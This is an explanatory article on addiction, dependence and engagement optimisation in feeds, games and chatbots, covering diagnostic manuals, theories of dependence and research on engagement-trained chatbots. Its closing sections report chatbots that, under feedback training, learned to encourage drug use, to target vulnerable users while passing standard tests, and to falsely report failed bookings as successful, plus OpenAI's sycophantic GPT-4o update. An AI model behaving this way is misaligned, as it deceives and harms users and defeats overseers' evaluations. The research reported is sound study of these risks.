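# Addiction and dependence risks from persuasive and adaptive AI systems, and the laws meant to limit them

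## What addiction, dependence and engagement optimisation mean

An adaptive system is software that changes what it shows or says in response to what a user has done or said. Social media feeds, many video games and modern chatbots are adaptive. Persuasive technology is designed to change what people think or do. A system is both adaptive and persuasive when a company uses what it learns about people to keep them watching, playing or talking. Engagement optimisation means choosing or training a system's behaviour to increase measures of use, such as minutes, messages or return visits. Doctors, parents and legislators worry that some people lose control over their use of these systems, or come to feel they cannot do without them, while the companies that run them earn more as a result.

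This concern first arose with feeds and games and now extends to chatbots. A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, acts as a friend, partner or confidant. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, takes on any task, although some people also use it for company. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, lists addictive behaviours and emotional dependence among the harms linked to companion chatbots. It also cautions that much of the evidence comes from short studies or from the companies themselves. The laws that already restrict some of these products define "addictive" in different ways, so the word's medical meaning is a useful starting point.

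### What the diagnostic manuals recognise

Psychiatrists work from two reference books: the World Health Organization (WHO)'s International Classification of Diseases, now in its eleventh revision (ICD-11), and the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders, whose current edition is DSM-5-TR. Both recognise gambling disorder, but they differ on whether to recognise a disorder involving video games.

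ICD-11 treats gaming disorder as a full diagnosis. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three features: impaired control over gaming, giving gaming increasing priority until it takes precedence over other interests and daily activities, and continuing or escalating gaming despite negative consequences. The pattern must also significantly impair family, social, educational, working or other important areas of life, and would normally have lasted at least 12 months. According to *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025), clinicians may shorten that to six months in severe cases and should not diagnose the disorder from frequent gaming alone.

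DSM-5-TR is more cautious. Gambling is the only behavioural addiction (an addiction without a substance) that it identifies, as the American Psychiatric Association's *Internet Gaming* explains, and internet gaming disorder sits in a section for conditions that need further research. The proposed symptoms number nine:

- preoccupation with gaming
- withdrawal symptoms, such as irritability, when gaming is impossible
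- tolerance, meaning a need to play for longer to satisfy the urge
- failed attempts to cut down or quit
- loss of interest in other activities
- continued gaming despite problems
- deceiving others about the time spent
- gaming to relieve low moods
- a job or relationship lost or put at risk

Five of these within a year, together with significant impairment or distress, would be enough. The proposal covers only games, not social media, smartphones or general internet use.

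Prevalence estimates depend heavily on which diagnostic criteria are used. *Predictive power of the DSM-5 criteria for internet use disorder* cites a comparison among high-risk adolescents in Korea, in which 32.4% met the DSM-5 criteria and 6.4% met those of ICD-11. Musetti and colleagues attribute the higher ICD-11 threshold mainly to its emphasis on impairment. Broader concepts also produce higher estimates. The American Psychiatric Association cites 2017 research in which 0.3% to 1.0% of the general population might have qualified for internet gaming disorder, though it adds that later studies found higher rates. Problematic internet use may affect more than 10% of the world's population, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Problematic internet use* (2026), but this category is based on a questionnaire score rather than a diagnosis, so the figure does not show how many people have an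 addiction.

Neither manual lists an addiction to chatbots or to social media. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) confirms this for chatbots. A lawyer for Meta told a New Mexico jury that social media addiction "is not a thing" because DSM does not contain it. The American Psychiatric Association replied, in a statement to Engadget (*Meta really wants you to believe*), that the missing entry "does not mean it doesn't exist". The association is right that a condition can exist before a manual lists it, as gaming disorder did in 2018, the year before WHO's member states adopted it. But this doesn't show that social media addiction exists, and specialists remain unsure. Petros Levounis, a former president of the association, told Psychiatric Times (2026) that it may well prove to be a genuine disorder, though probably a less common one than people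 presume. The psychiatrist Allen Frances compares AI companies to drug cartels in *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), but still calls it "far too early" to add chatbot diagnoses to either manual.

### One user, two hours a day

Suppose someone talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening. That fact alone settles very little.

If the user opens the app after dinner out of routine, and skips it without a thought when friends visit, they have a habit. If the user spends the two hours drafting work emails and fixing a spreadsheet, the better term is practical reliance. An outage would slow this user down, and after a year they might write worse emails unaided, but they want the output and would happily get it from a rival product.

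Attachment is a bond with one particular chatbot, which may have a name and a shared history with the user. An attached user would not swap that chatbot for another. Attachment may comfort the user and need not do any harm.

Dependence begins when a user feels unable to do without the chatbot or is distressed at losing it. The dependence is emotional when they need it for comfort, company or reassurance. A user who cannot settle or sleep on an evening when the service is down is dependent, even if they hold down a job and see their friends. Dependence is hard to separate from attachment, since losing anything one is fond of hurts. Distress over a single missed evening is therefore better evidence of dependence than grief when a company withdraws a product for good.

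Addiction also requires that the user has lost control over their use and continues even though it is harming them. They may, for example, have repeatedly tried and failed to cut down, and the harm may be to their sleep, work or marriage.

Vasiliu describes a real patient, a 50-year-old man with a history of depression and no earlier addictive tendencies. He had ChatGPT play a woman modelled on an idol he admired, and over time he created five virtual lovers based on her, with whom he spent around two hours a day. His sleep and work suffered, and he reported rumination and considerable stress. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two sisterly figures and ruled out love as a theme, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. Harm and attachment are clear in this case, but impaired control is much less clear, because he reorganised his use within days and the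 account mentions no failed attempt to stop. His case is better described as problematic use, probably with emotional dependence, than as addiction.

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and found that researchers used "dependence", "addiction", "overreliance" and "compulsive use" interchangeably, sometimes without defining them. One 2025 paper described AI dependency as a recognised form of behavioural addiction, while another from the same year described dependence as generally less severe than addiction. The reviewers sorted the studies into those measuring compulsive use, cognitive over-reliance and emotional dependence. Compulsive use was correlated with depression, loneliness and social anxiety, while over-reliance was correlated with academic stress and trust in AI. *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?* uses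 "dependence" to mean handing one's thinking over to AI, which is practical reliance in the sense used above. A headline that some share of students are "dependent on AI" can therefore refer to students who are lonely or to students who no longer write their own essays.

### Heavy use and illness

Some psychologists think it is a mistake to describe AI use in the vocabulary of addiction. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) points out that new technologies have set off moral panics before, and that researchers had already built at least four scales of "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. Such scales presuppose that heavy use is a sign of addiction, so someone who thinks about ChatGPT often and uses it more each month scores points for preoccupation and tolerance, as would anyone learning to use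 a good tool at work. The paper says that evidence of impaired control, distress and functional impairment is lacking, and warns of needless treatment and excessive regulation.

Research on gaming supports part of this complaint. In one sample that Musetti and colleagues cite, 77.3% of regular gamers met the criterion of cognitive salience (games occupied their thoughts). Hours played are also a poor guide to whether someone has a problem. Another study sorted online gamers into four types. "Passionate" gamers played for more than four hours a day but showed little psychological maladjustment. A "preoccupied" group had high levels of anxiety and depression but did not play for especially long. Only the "disordered" group combined long hours (more than six a day) with addiction-like symptoms and the worst functioning.

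Defenders of the concept of chatbot addiction define it by impaired control together with harm, not by hours of use, as the ICD-11 criteria for gaming disorder already do. Critics apply nearly the same test, so the dispute is over whether more than a few chatbot users meet it. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents 334 Reddit entries in which people describe conflict with the rest of their lives and relapse after trying to quit. These entries can show that such experiences occur, but not how common they are, because the posters were self-selected. The posters also diagnosed themselves, and no clinician examined them.

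A harder problem is that many of these users were already unhappy. *Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale* sets out one operational definition, which excludes behaviour explained by an underlying disorder or used as a coping strategy. Read strictly, it would rule out Vasiliu's patient and most people who turn to a chatbot because they are lonely. That seems too strict, since doctors do not withhold a diagnosis of alcohol addiction because the patient drinks to cope. But it is fair to ask whether the behaviour is a disorder of its own. A study of 3,034 adolescents in Singapore, also cited by Musetti and colleagues, concluded that gaming problems were better understood as a consequence of other mental disorders than as a separate condition. Even the recognised diagnosis is unstable. In another study, the diagnosis of 60.4% of participants with gaming disorder had changed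 a year later.

### From slot machines to companions

Histories of engagement optimisation usually begin with the slot machine. It pays out after an unpredictable number of plays, a schedule that the psychologist B. F. Skinner had found to keep laboratory animals responding at a high and steady rate, and its makers came to judge their designs by "time on device". In the late 1990s the Stanford researcher B. J. Fogg began to study computers as persuaders and popularised the term "persuasive technology". Social media companies then built feeds without a natural end, in which the next swipe may or may not bring something good, and game studios began to sell loot boxes, virtual containers whose contents the player learns only after paying. Chatbots have a separate origin in ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist with keywords and scripted replies. Companions such as Replika, launched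 in 2017, combine chatbot conversation with the daily streaks and prompts of games. The slot machine comparison fits them only loosely. Vasiliu observes that social media gives unpredictable feedback, whereas a chatbot's reply is immediate and guaranteed. The content of the reply is still uncertain, and Shen and colleagues cite research that identifies this variability, along with empathy and agreeableness, as a possible cause of addictive use. Theories of dependence address whether such rewards can drive people to seek an experience they no longer much enjoy.

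### How a feed and a chatbot adapt

A recommender feed adapts by prediction. For each item it could show, a model estimates how likely this user is to like it, comment on it, share it or watch it to the end. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the highest score first:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

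In a hypothetical feed that gives a like a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10, a pleasant clip with a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.4. An infuriating clip with a 10% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a comment scores 0.7, so it ranks higher. Whatever the user does next becomes data for later predictions. Users can become dependent without anyone intending it. The weights alone determine what the feed optimises for, so if a company gives weight to minutes watched, the feed will favour whatever keeps each person watching longest.

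Games can similarly adjust difficulty to keep players, who quit when a game is too hard or too easy. Musetti and colleagues describe algorithms that adapt play to each player's profile in order to optimise engagement and playtime.

A chatbot adapts in several ways, the slowest of which is training. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in huge quantities of text, then refine it using human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The Congressional Research Service describes this method as trial and error in which the model earns a "reward" for responses people prefer. In a common version, raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers the second model scores highly. If raters prefer to hear that they are right, the chatbot will learn to agree with them.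 This is one source of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

Training of this kind fits the chatbot to people in general, and the chatbot adapts to each person later, during use. Within a conversation, the model receives everything said so far as part of its input, so its tone and subject follow the user's. The underlying model usually stays the same between conversations, but many products save notes about the user or search old chats for relevant passages, then give these to the model with the new message. The chatbot may therefore ask in June about a divorce the user mentioned in March.

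A chatbot can adapt closely to a person without anyone having optimised it for engagement. Raters who judge single answers do not measure whether the user comes back. A developer could also reward the model for longer conversations or return visits. The chatbot would then resemble a feed that writes its own content instead of choosing from what others have posted.

### What companies count, and what pays

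Companies that run such products commonly track daily and monthly active users, and the ratio of daily to monthly users, which shows the share of monthly users who are active on a typical day. They also track session length, the number of messages, retention (the share of new users still active after a day, a week or a month) and churn (the share of subscribers who cancel). None of these metrics distinguishes habitual users from dependent ones.

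Companies profit most directly from users' time when they sell advertising, because each extra minute lets them show more adverts. In an opinion piece in Psychiatric Times, Frances argues that chatbot companies give their products away to make everyone dependent, then make money from engagement through advertising, data sales and business licences. The piece includes no company records showing that dependence was the aim.

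A subscription business earns the same flat monthly fee whether a customer sends ten messages or ten thousand, and every message adds to its computing costs. Its income depends on renewals, so it has less reason than a business funded by advertising to want long sessions, and more reason to want customers who can't bring themselves to cancel. Free-to-play games instead make their money from small purchases inside the game. According to Musetti and colleagues, most of the top-grossing mobile games contain loot boxes, and such games are largely available to children of 12 and over.

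Attachment is valuable under any of these models because it makes leaving harder for the user. Shen and colleagues reproduce a 2025 message in which Character.AI warned people about to delete their accounts that they would lose their characters, their chats and "the love that we shared".

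## Theories of how an adaptive system could create dependence

Most theories of dependence on software come from research on laboratory animals, drug users, gamblers and lonely people, and apply to feeds and chatbots by analogy. Four theories recur: that unpredictable rewards keep people responding, that repeated use becomes a habit, that people can come to want an experience more without liking it more, and that a chatbot can replace human company. Economists also dispute whether heavy use shows that people value a product or that they have lost control of their use.

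### Rewards on an unpredictable schedule

Around 1930, Skinner was running short of the food pellets he gave rats for pressing a bar, so he stopped rewarding every press. To his amazement, the rats pressed more. Carl Cheney tells this story in a foreword to Ferster and Skinner's *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), which reports the effects of varying the timing of rewards. Their results cover about 250 million responses, mostly pecks by pigeons, over more than 70,000 hours.

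A schedule can tie the reward to the number of responses (a ratio schedule) or to the time since the last reward (an interval schedule), and either can be fixed or vary around an average. Ratio schedules produce faster responding and variable schedules produce steadier responding, according to the textbook summary in Macmillan's *Intermittent reinforcement schedules*. A variable-ratio schedule combines the two effects, because responding faster brings rewards sooner and any response might be rewarded. An animal on a fixed ratio tends to pause after each reward, because the next one is always a set number of responses away, but on a variable ratio it has no reason to pause. Long runs without reward are also normal on a variable ratio, so they give the animal little reason to stop. Skinner called this schedule "the heart of all gambling devices and systems" in a passage reproduced in the B.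 F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 10* (2022).

Scrolling a feed resembles a variable-ratio schedule, since faster swiping brings the next good item sooner. Checking a phone for a friend's message is closer to a variable-interval schedule, because checking more often doesn't make the message arrive sooner. A chatbot fits neither pattern well because it answers every message, though a user who gets a dull answer can rephrase and try again. In principle, an adaptive system could also learn how much disappointment each user will tolerate before leaving and space out the good items accordingly, which a machine with fixed odds cannot do.

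Skinner did not regard the schedule itself as an addiction. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *About Behaviorism, Chapter 4*, he wrote that the same schedule affects explorers, inventors, scientists and artists, whose hard work people attribute to "dedication rather than compulsion". The schedule can explain why someone keeps responding, but not why the same activity harms one person and makes another's career.

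### Habit

In the habit account, a person first does something for its result. If they repeat it in the same setting, the setting begins to trigger the action directly, and eventually they act without thinking about the result. Researchers test for this in animals by making the reward worthless and seeing whether the animal still works for it. Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins built a theory of addiction on this idea, in which voluntary actions become habitual and then compulsive. *Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction* summarises their evidence that brain activity shifts during this process from the ventral to the dorsal part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain involved in reward and movement.

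The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge doubt that habit can explain so much of addiction. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), they retell an anecdote from an earlier psychologist, Guthrie, who was recommending apples to a visitor as a way to avoid smoking. The visitor pointed out that Guthrie had just finished an apple and was smoking. Guthrie's habit had taken over because his attention was elsewhere. Robinson and Berridge argue that addiction is different, because people addicted to illegal drugs need ingenuity to find money, a dealer and a deal, often in new circumstances each day. An animal that keeps working for a worthless reward may also do so for reasons other than habit, including a strong urge.

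The same objection applies to software. Habit explains well why someone opens an app on the train without deciding to, and why they then keep swiping. It explains a long conversation less well, because the user has to compose their side sentence by sentence, and it does not explain why a teenager would work out how to get around a parent's block.

### Wanting and liking

Robinson and Berridge's own theory, first published in 1993, starts from dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Most researchers in the 1980s thought dopamine produced pleasure. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes, much as human infants do, which lets experimenters measure pleasure separately from effort. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in key brain regions never sought out food or any other reward, yet they still licked their lips when experimenters put something sweet in their mouths. When experimenters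 stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food harder but showed no more pleasure in eating it. On this evidence, dopamine drives "wanting" rather than liking.

According to the theory, repeated, intermittent use of a drug makes the dopamine system over-react in susceptible people, and the change persists for months or years after they stop. Because this system drives wanting, cues such as the sight of the drug set off bursts of desire that grow stronger over time, whether or not the drug still gives as much pleasure. This would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended, which the older view that addicts take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal has trouble explaining. The theory also allows for most people who try heroin (60–75%, on the figures Robinson and Berridge cite) not becoming addicted.

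Wanting in this sense can be unconscious. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both were worthless and they were choosing equally between them, but they pressed the cocaine button more. The theory also doesn't require liking to fall, only that wanting outgrow it. A ten-year study of drinkers found that those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

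Robinson and Berridge designed the theory for drugs and later extended it to behaviour. Their most striking evidence comes from people with Parkinson's disease who take medicines that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Up to 45% of them may experience strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. This shows that an over-stimulated dopamine system can make ordinary activities compulsive, but not that those activities can over-stimulate the system without a drug. For that, Robinson and Berridge rely on brain imaging of people with gambling, binge-eating and pornography problems, who react strongly to the relevant cues. It is hard to tell from such images whether the reaction came before the problem or after it.

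Rats are more attracted to a cue that predicts a reward half the time than to one that predicts it every time, which connects this theory with Skinner's schedules. A notification that only sometimes leads to something good might therefore attract people more than one that always does. Researchers have begun to test the theory on chatbots. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long trial that measured wanting and liking separately.

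### Displacement of human company

Kirk and colleagues distinguish severe dependence, which they consider rare, from a milder and more common pattern in which an activity displaces sleep, exercise or socialising. They also note a concern that intimacy on demand could crowd out human company. In theory, this could happen when a lonely person turns to a companion chatbot that is always available and never tired or busy. Talking to it eases the loneliness, so they have less reason to ring a friend that evening. Friends who do not hear from them call less often, and talking to people starts to feel harder than talking to the chatbot. The person is then lonelier when the chatbot is off, and needs it more.

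In this account, dependence grows because the alternatives to the chatbot get worse. This can happen even if the chatbot becomes no more compelling and the user enjoys it as much as on the first day. This account best fits emotional dependence.

The theory's weak point is its assumption that chatbots replace time with friends. An hour with a chatbot may instead replace an hour of television, and someone who sees nobody has no time with friends to lose. A chatbot might even help a shy person rehearse a difficult conversation. The same correlation would also appear if people turned to chatbots after their friendships had lapsed. Only studies that follow people over time, or assign chatbot use at random, can separate these possibilities.

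### Rational addicts and divided selves

All four accounts leave open whether the user is worse off. The best-known argument that addicts are doing the best they can comes from the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, describe a person whose enjoyment depends on present consumption, c, and on a stock of past consumption, S. The stock grows with use and fades at a steady rate, δ:

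change in S = c − δS

A harmful addiction has two properties. Reinforcement means that consuming more now leads to consuming more later. Tolerance means that a given amount satisfies less the more one has consumed before. The person in the model foresees both, and still consumes if the benefits outweigh the full price, which includes the future damage. For such a person, present use raises later use only when

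(σ + 2δ) × a > b

where σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, a measures how much past use adds to the appeal of the next unit, and b measures how steeply the burden of past use mounts as the stock builds up. People who care little about the future are therefore more prone to harmful addictions. The definition also covers beneficial addictions, such as jogging or religion, in which past use makes life better.

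When reinforcement is strong, Becker and Murphy's model has a tipping point. Consumption falls to zero if a person's stock of past consumption is below a threshold, and rises to a high level if it is above. A temporary shock such as a divorce or a lost job can push someone over the threshold and leave them addicted after the stress has passed. This could plausibly happen with a companion chatbot after a break-up. Becker and Murphy accept that such people are often miserable, but argue that they "would be even more unhappy" if someone stopped them from consuming. If that is right, a law that caps minutes of use would hurt the people it was meant to protect.

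The model predicts that addicts who look ahead will cut down when they learn that the price is going to rise. Early tests compared one year's smoking with the next year's cigarette prices and seemed to confirm this. But in 2001 Gruber and Köszegi pointed out in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* that American states had enacted only 8 of 160 tax changes a year or more in advance, so few smokers could have known about them that early. They looked instead at the months between a tax rise becoming law and taking effect, and found that smoking did fall then.

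This rules out smokers who ignore the future altogether, but not smokers who lack self-control. Gruber and Köszegi built a second model in which people look ahead but give extra weight to the present, so they sincerely plan to quit tomorrow and then change their minds. It fits the data as well as Becker and Murphy's model of rational addiction, but leads to very different policy advice. Under Becker and Murphy's model, a government should tax cigarettes only for the harm smokers do to others. If smokers break their own resolutions, the tax should also count the harm they do to themselves, which Gruber and Köszegi put at around $30 a pack, or 100 times the harm to others. Age may matter too, since Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more short-sightedly than older and better educated ones.

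Both sides know that addicts often try to quit and fail. Becker and Murphy compare a smoker who says they want to quit but can't with a single person who says they want to marry but can't. Each is still looking for a way to do it that seems worth the sacrifice. A better test of the rational model is whether people try to restrict their own future choices, for example by giving a friend the password to an app. Someone who trusts their future self has little reason to do this. Gruber and Köszegi cite smokers' demand for such restrictions as evidence against the model.

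Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan brought the dispute to online platforms. A guest at a party may empty a bowl of crisps while hoping that the host will not refill it, and a host who judges by consumption will refill it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model the guest as two selves. The thoughtful self gets an average value v from each item in a feed and could get W by spending the time elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability q that this self is still interested. The impulsive self moves straight on to the next item with probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness", before the thoughtful self can intervene. A visit therefore consists of a worthwhile stretch and an overrun, in which the user gains nothing and loses W on each item:

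expected length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8. With no moreishness, a visit lasts 5 items on average and the benefit is 10. If the content becomes more moreish, so that p is 0.8, the visit lengthens to 9 items and the benefit falls to 6. At 0.9, the visit lasts 14 items and the benefit is only 1. Slightly above that, the benefit would turn negative, and the user, foreseeing this, stops visiting. A company that tracks only the length of visits would see steady improvement until the user suddenly left. Better content also lengthens visits. Raising q to 0.9 with no moreishness gives 10 items and a benefit of 20, so the company cannot tell from the length of visits alone whether its content has become better or more moreish.

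In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. They suggest that platforms survey users to find out whether longer visits leave them more or less satisfied. The model has two limits. It treats the thoughtful self's preferences as the real ones, which is a value judgement about which wishes count. Also, unlike in Becker and Murphy's model, the pull of the content does not grow with past use, so the model explains why people stay too long on a given evening but not how they become dependent over a month.

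### A worked example

The following example is invented and describes no actual product. A company is choosing between two conversational styles for a chatbot. Style A gets 20 minutes of use a day and gives 1 unit of enjoyment a minute, every day. Style B builds up a habit, S, which starts at 0. It gets 20 + 0.5S minutes a day and gives 1 − S/50 units a minute. Each day S becomes 0.9S plus a tenth of that day's minutes. Counting the first day as day 0, style B develops like this:

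| Day | Habit (S) | Minutes | Enjoyment per minute | Enjoyment per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 1.00 | 20 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 24.5 | 0.82 | 20.1 |
| 10 | 16.1 | 28.0 | 0.68 | 19.0 |
| 30 | 31.4 | 35.7 | 0.37 | 13.3 |
| Long run | 40 | 40 | 0.20 | 8 |

On day 5, style B is ahead of style A on both minutes and enjoyment. On day 6, B's daily enjoyment drops below 20 units and never recovers. B still leads over the first week, with 159 minutes against 140 and 140.9 units of enjoyment against 140. The lead in enjoyment is too small for a real test to detect, but the company would see a clear rise in use and no sign of harm, so it would choose B. In the long run, its users would spend twice as long with the chatbot as they would with style A and get two-fifths of the enjoyment.

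Three assumptions produce this result. The first is that habit raises use. Otherwise, B would get the same 20 minutes as A with less enjoyment from day 1, and the company would have no reason to choose it. The second is that nine-tenths of the habit carries over from one day to the next. Without that carry-over, S would settle at about 2, B would stay slightly ahead of A for ever, and the short test would have picked the right style. The third is that enjoyment per minute falls as the habit grows.

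A defender of style B would dispute the last of these. If enjoyment stayed at 1 unit a minute, B would give 40 units a day in the long run against A's 20, and a company that rejected B for fear of dependence would halve its users' enjoyment. If enjoyment per minute fell by S/80 instead of S/50, the two styles would tie, and with any smaller fall B would give more. People do enjoy some things more with practice, such as playing a musical instrument, so a rise in daily minutes doesn't show whether enjoyment is rising or falling.

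This is a good reply, and researchers can test it only by measuring enjoyment over weeks or months. But it leaves out what the user gives up to spend an extra 20 minutes a day in the app. If sleep or time with friends would have given them more than 1 unit of enjoyment a minute, they are worse off even if the chatbot stays as enjoyable as ever. Users can also be dependent on a chatbot they still enjoy. Someone who gets 40 units a day may be unable to cope with an evening's outage.

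### Why nobody need intend it

The company in the example compared two styles and kept the one that people used more, without intending to create a habit. Its data did not include S. A longer test would have helped only if the company had measured enjoyment, because B is ahead on minutes every day after the first. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly conclude that a platform can make its users worse off if it infers what they want from what they do, even when its only goal is their welfare.

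Software that learns from its users can also create dependence without anyone choosing between styles. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) says that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if it increases the reward the system receives in training. If a recommender earns reward for watch time, and users who have spent hours on a long video series keep watching, then the recommender has an incentive to steer people into long series. Nobody has to program this behaviour or know about it. Likewise, a chatbot that learns from its users' approval has an incentive to foster a bond with them if doing so would raise its ratings.

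Carroll and colleagues note that a system may never find the behaviour it has an incentive to adopt, because it has too little data, training or influence over people. How far ahead the system optimises also matters. No recommender can addict someone with a single item, but one that maximises use over many steps could shift a person gradually. In the worked example, a system rewarded for a month's total minutes would gain by raising S early on. If it were rewarded only for today's minutes, it would gain nothing from tomorrow's habit, though it might still build one as a side effect.

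Carroll and colleagues use the word "intent" only for systems that behave as though they were planning towards a goal, and stress that designers remain responsible either way. They suggest that designers could penalise a system for influencing people, or have it optimise as though its outputs had no effect on what users will later want. Such changes might stop a system from learning to cultivate habits, but a company could still cultivate them by accident if it chose features by how many minutes people spent using them in a week-long test.

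## Training experiments and audits of chatbots

At least one company, Chai Research, has trained a chatbot to keep people talking and published its method and results. Its app lets people chat with characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company started with GPT-J, a freely available language model, and trained it further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland.

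The company then trained a second, much smaller model, called a reward model, on logs of its users' conversations to predict whether a user would keep chatting after a given reply. The logs already showed where each conversation stopped, so nobody had to label the replies by hand. In the live app, GPT-J generated four replies to every message, and the user saw only the one that the reward model scored highest. Conversations were up to 70% longer than those of users whose chatbot had no reward model.

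The company also followed new users for 30 days, using three versions of the reward model. They differed in whether they predicted that the user would carry on chatting, that the user would accept a reply without pressing the button for a different one, or both:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User carries on chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
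| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains. If 10 of every 100 new users would otherwise have come back on day 30, the last version would have brought back 13. The version that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest effect on whether people came back, so companies may end up with different chatbots depending on whether they reward long sessions or return visits.

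Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk for longer when they are enjoying themselves, but they did not ask users whether they were. Some of the gain probably came from better replies, since a user who accepts a reply is presumably happier with it than one who asks for another. But the replies may also have become more "moreish" in Kleinberg and colleagues' sense, and Chai's figures cannot show how much each contributed. The figures do show that a company can substantially increase use with its own logs and a small model. Reward models trained to predict star ratings had a smaller effect, lengthening conversations by less than 10%, perhaps partly because users gave the top mark to 84% of the messages they rated.

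### Rewarding the approval of simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested Carroll and colleagues' earlier argument about incentives by checking whether a chatbot rewarded for approval would find harmful ways to get it. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations, they retrained the chatbot to imitate its best-rated replies and avoid its worst-rated ones. The technique, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each reply, the kind of feedback companies get from users for free.

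The experiment had four settings. In the first, a user told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs. In the second, a user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. In the third, users asked for advice on whether to try something harmful, and in the fourth, they asked about politics. The simulated users tended to reward bad responses. Those tempted by drugs, for example, gave higher ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use, theft and violence, and telling users that failed bookings had gone through. It also left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with political views, however extreme.

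Real people who confide in a therapist often want honest advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement. The background notes on this minority suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving everyone else proper advice. This earned the highest average rating because each group got the response it rewarded. The chatbot used the background notes to tell the groups apart, and it still did so when the notes did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

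A company could easily miss behaviour that affects so few users. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original model, and even the versions trained entirely on exploitable users often looked normal.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the chatbot behaved almost as badly in the therapy setting, but it did better on standard tests, which could give a company false confidence. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, screen the conversations and discard harmful ones before training. Filtering often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to talk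 users out of booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. This is harder to detect because such advice can be sincere.

The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment shows what training does if exploitable users exist, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues reply that one in fifty is enough, which fairly answers the objection that most people are more sensible than the simulated users. A more serious limit for studying dependence is that the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Attempts to train over as many as ten exchanges were unstable and produced no clear increase in harm, so the experiment does not test the theory that a system optimising further ahead would gradually build up a user's habit.

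### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a milder version of the same problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT and since retired. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

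The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

OpenAI's tests before the release resembled the short trial in the invented example of styles A and B. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over such concerns even when the figures look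 good.

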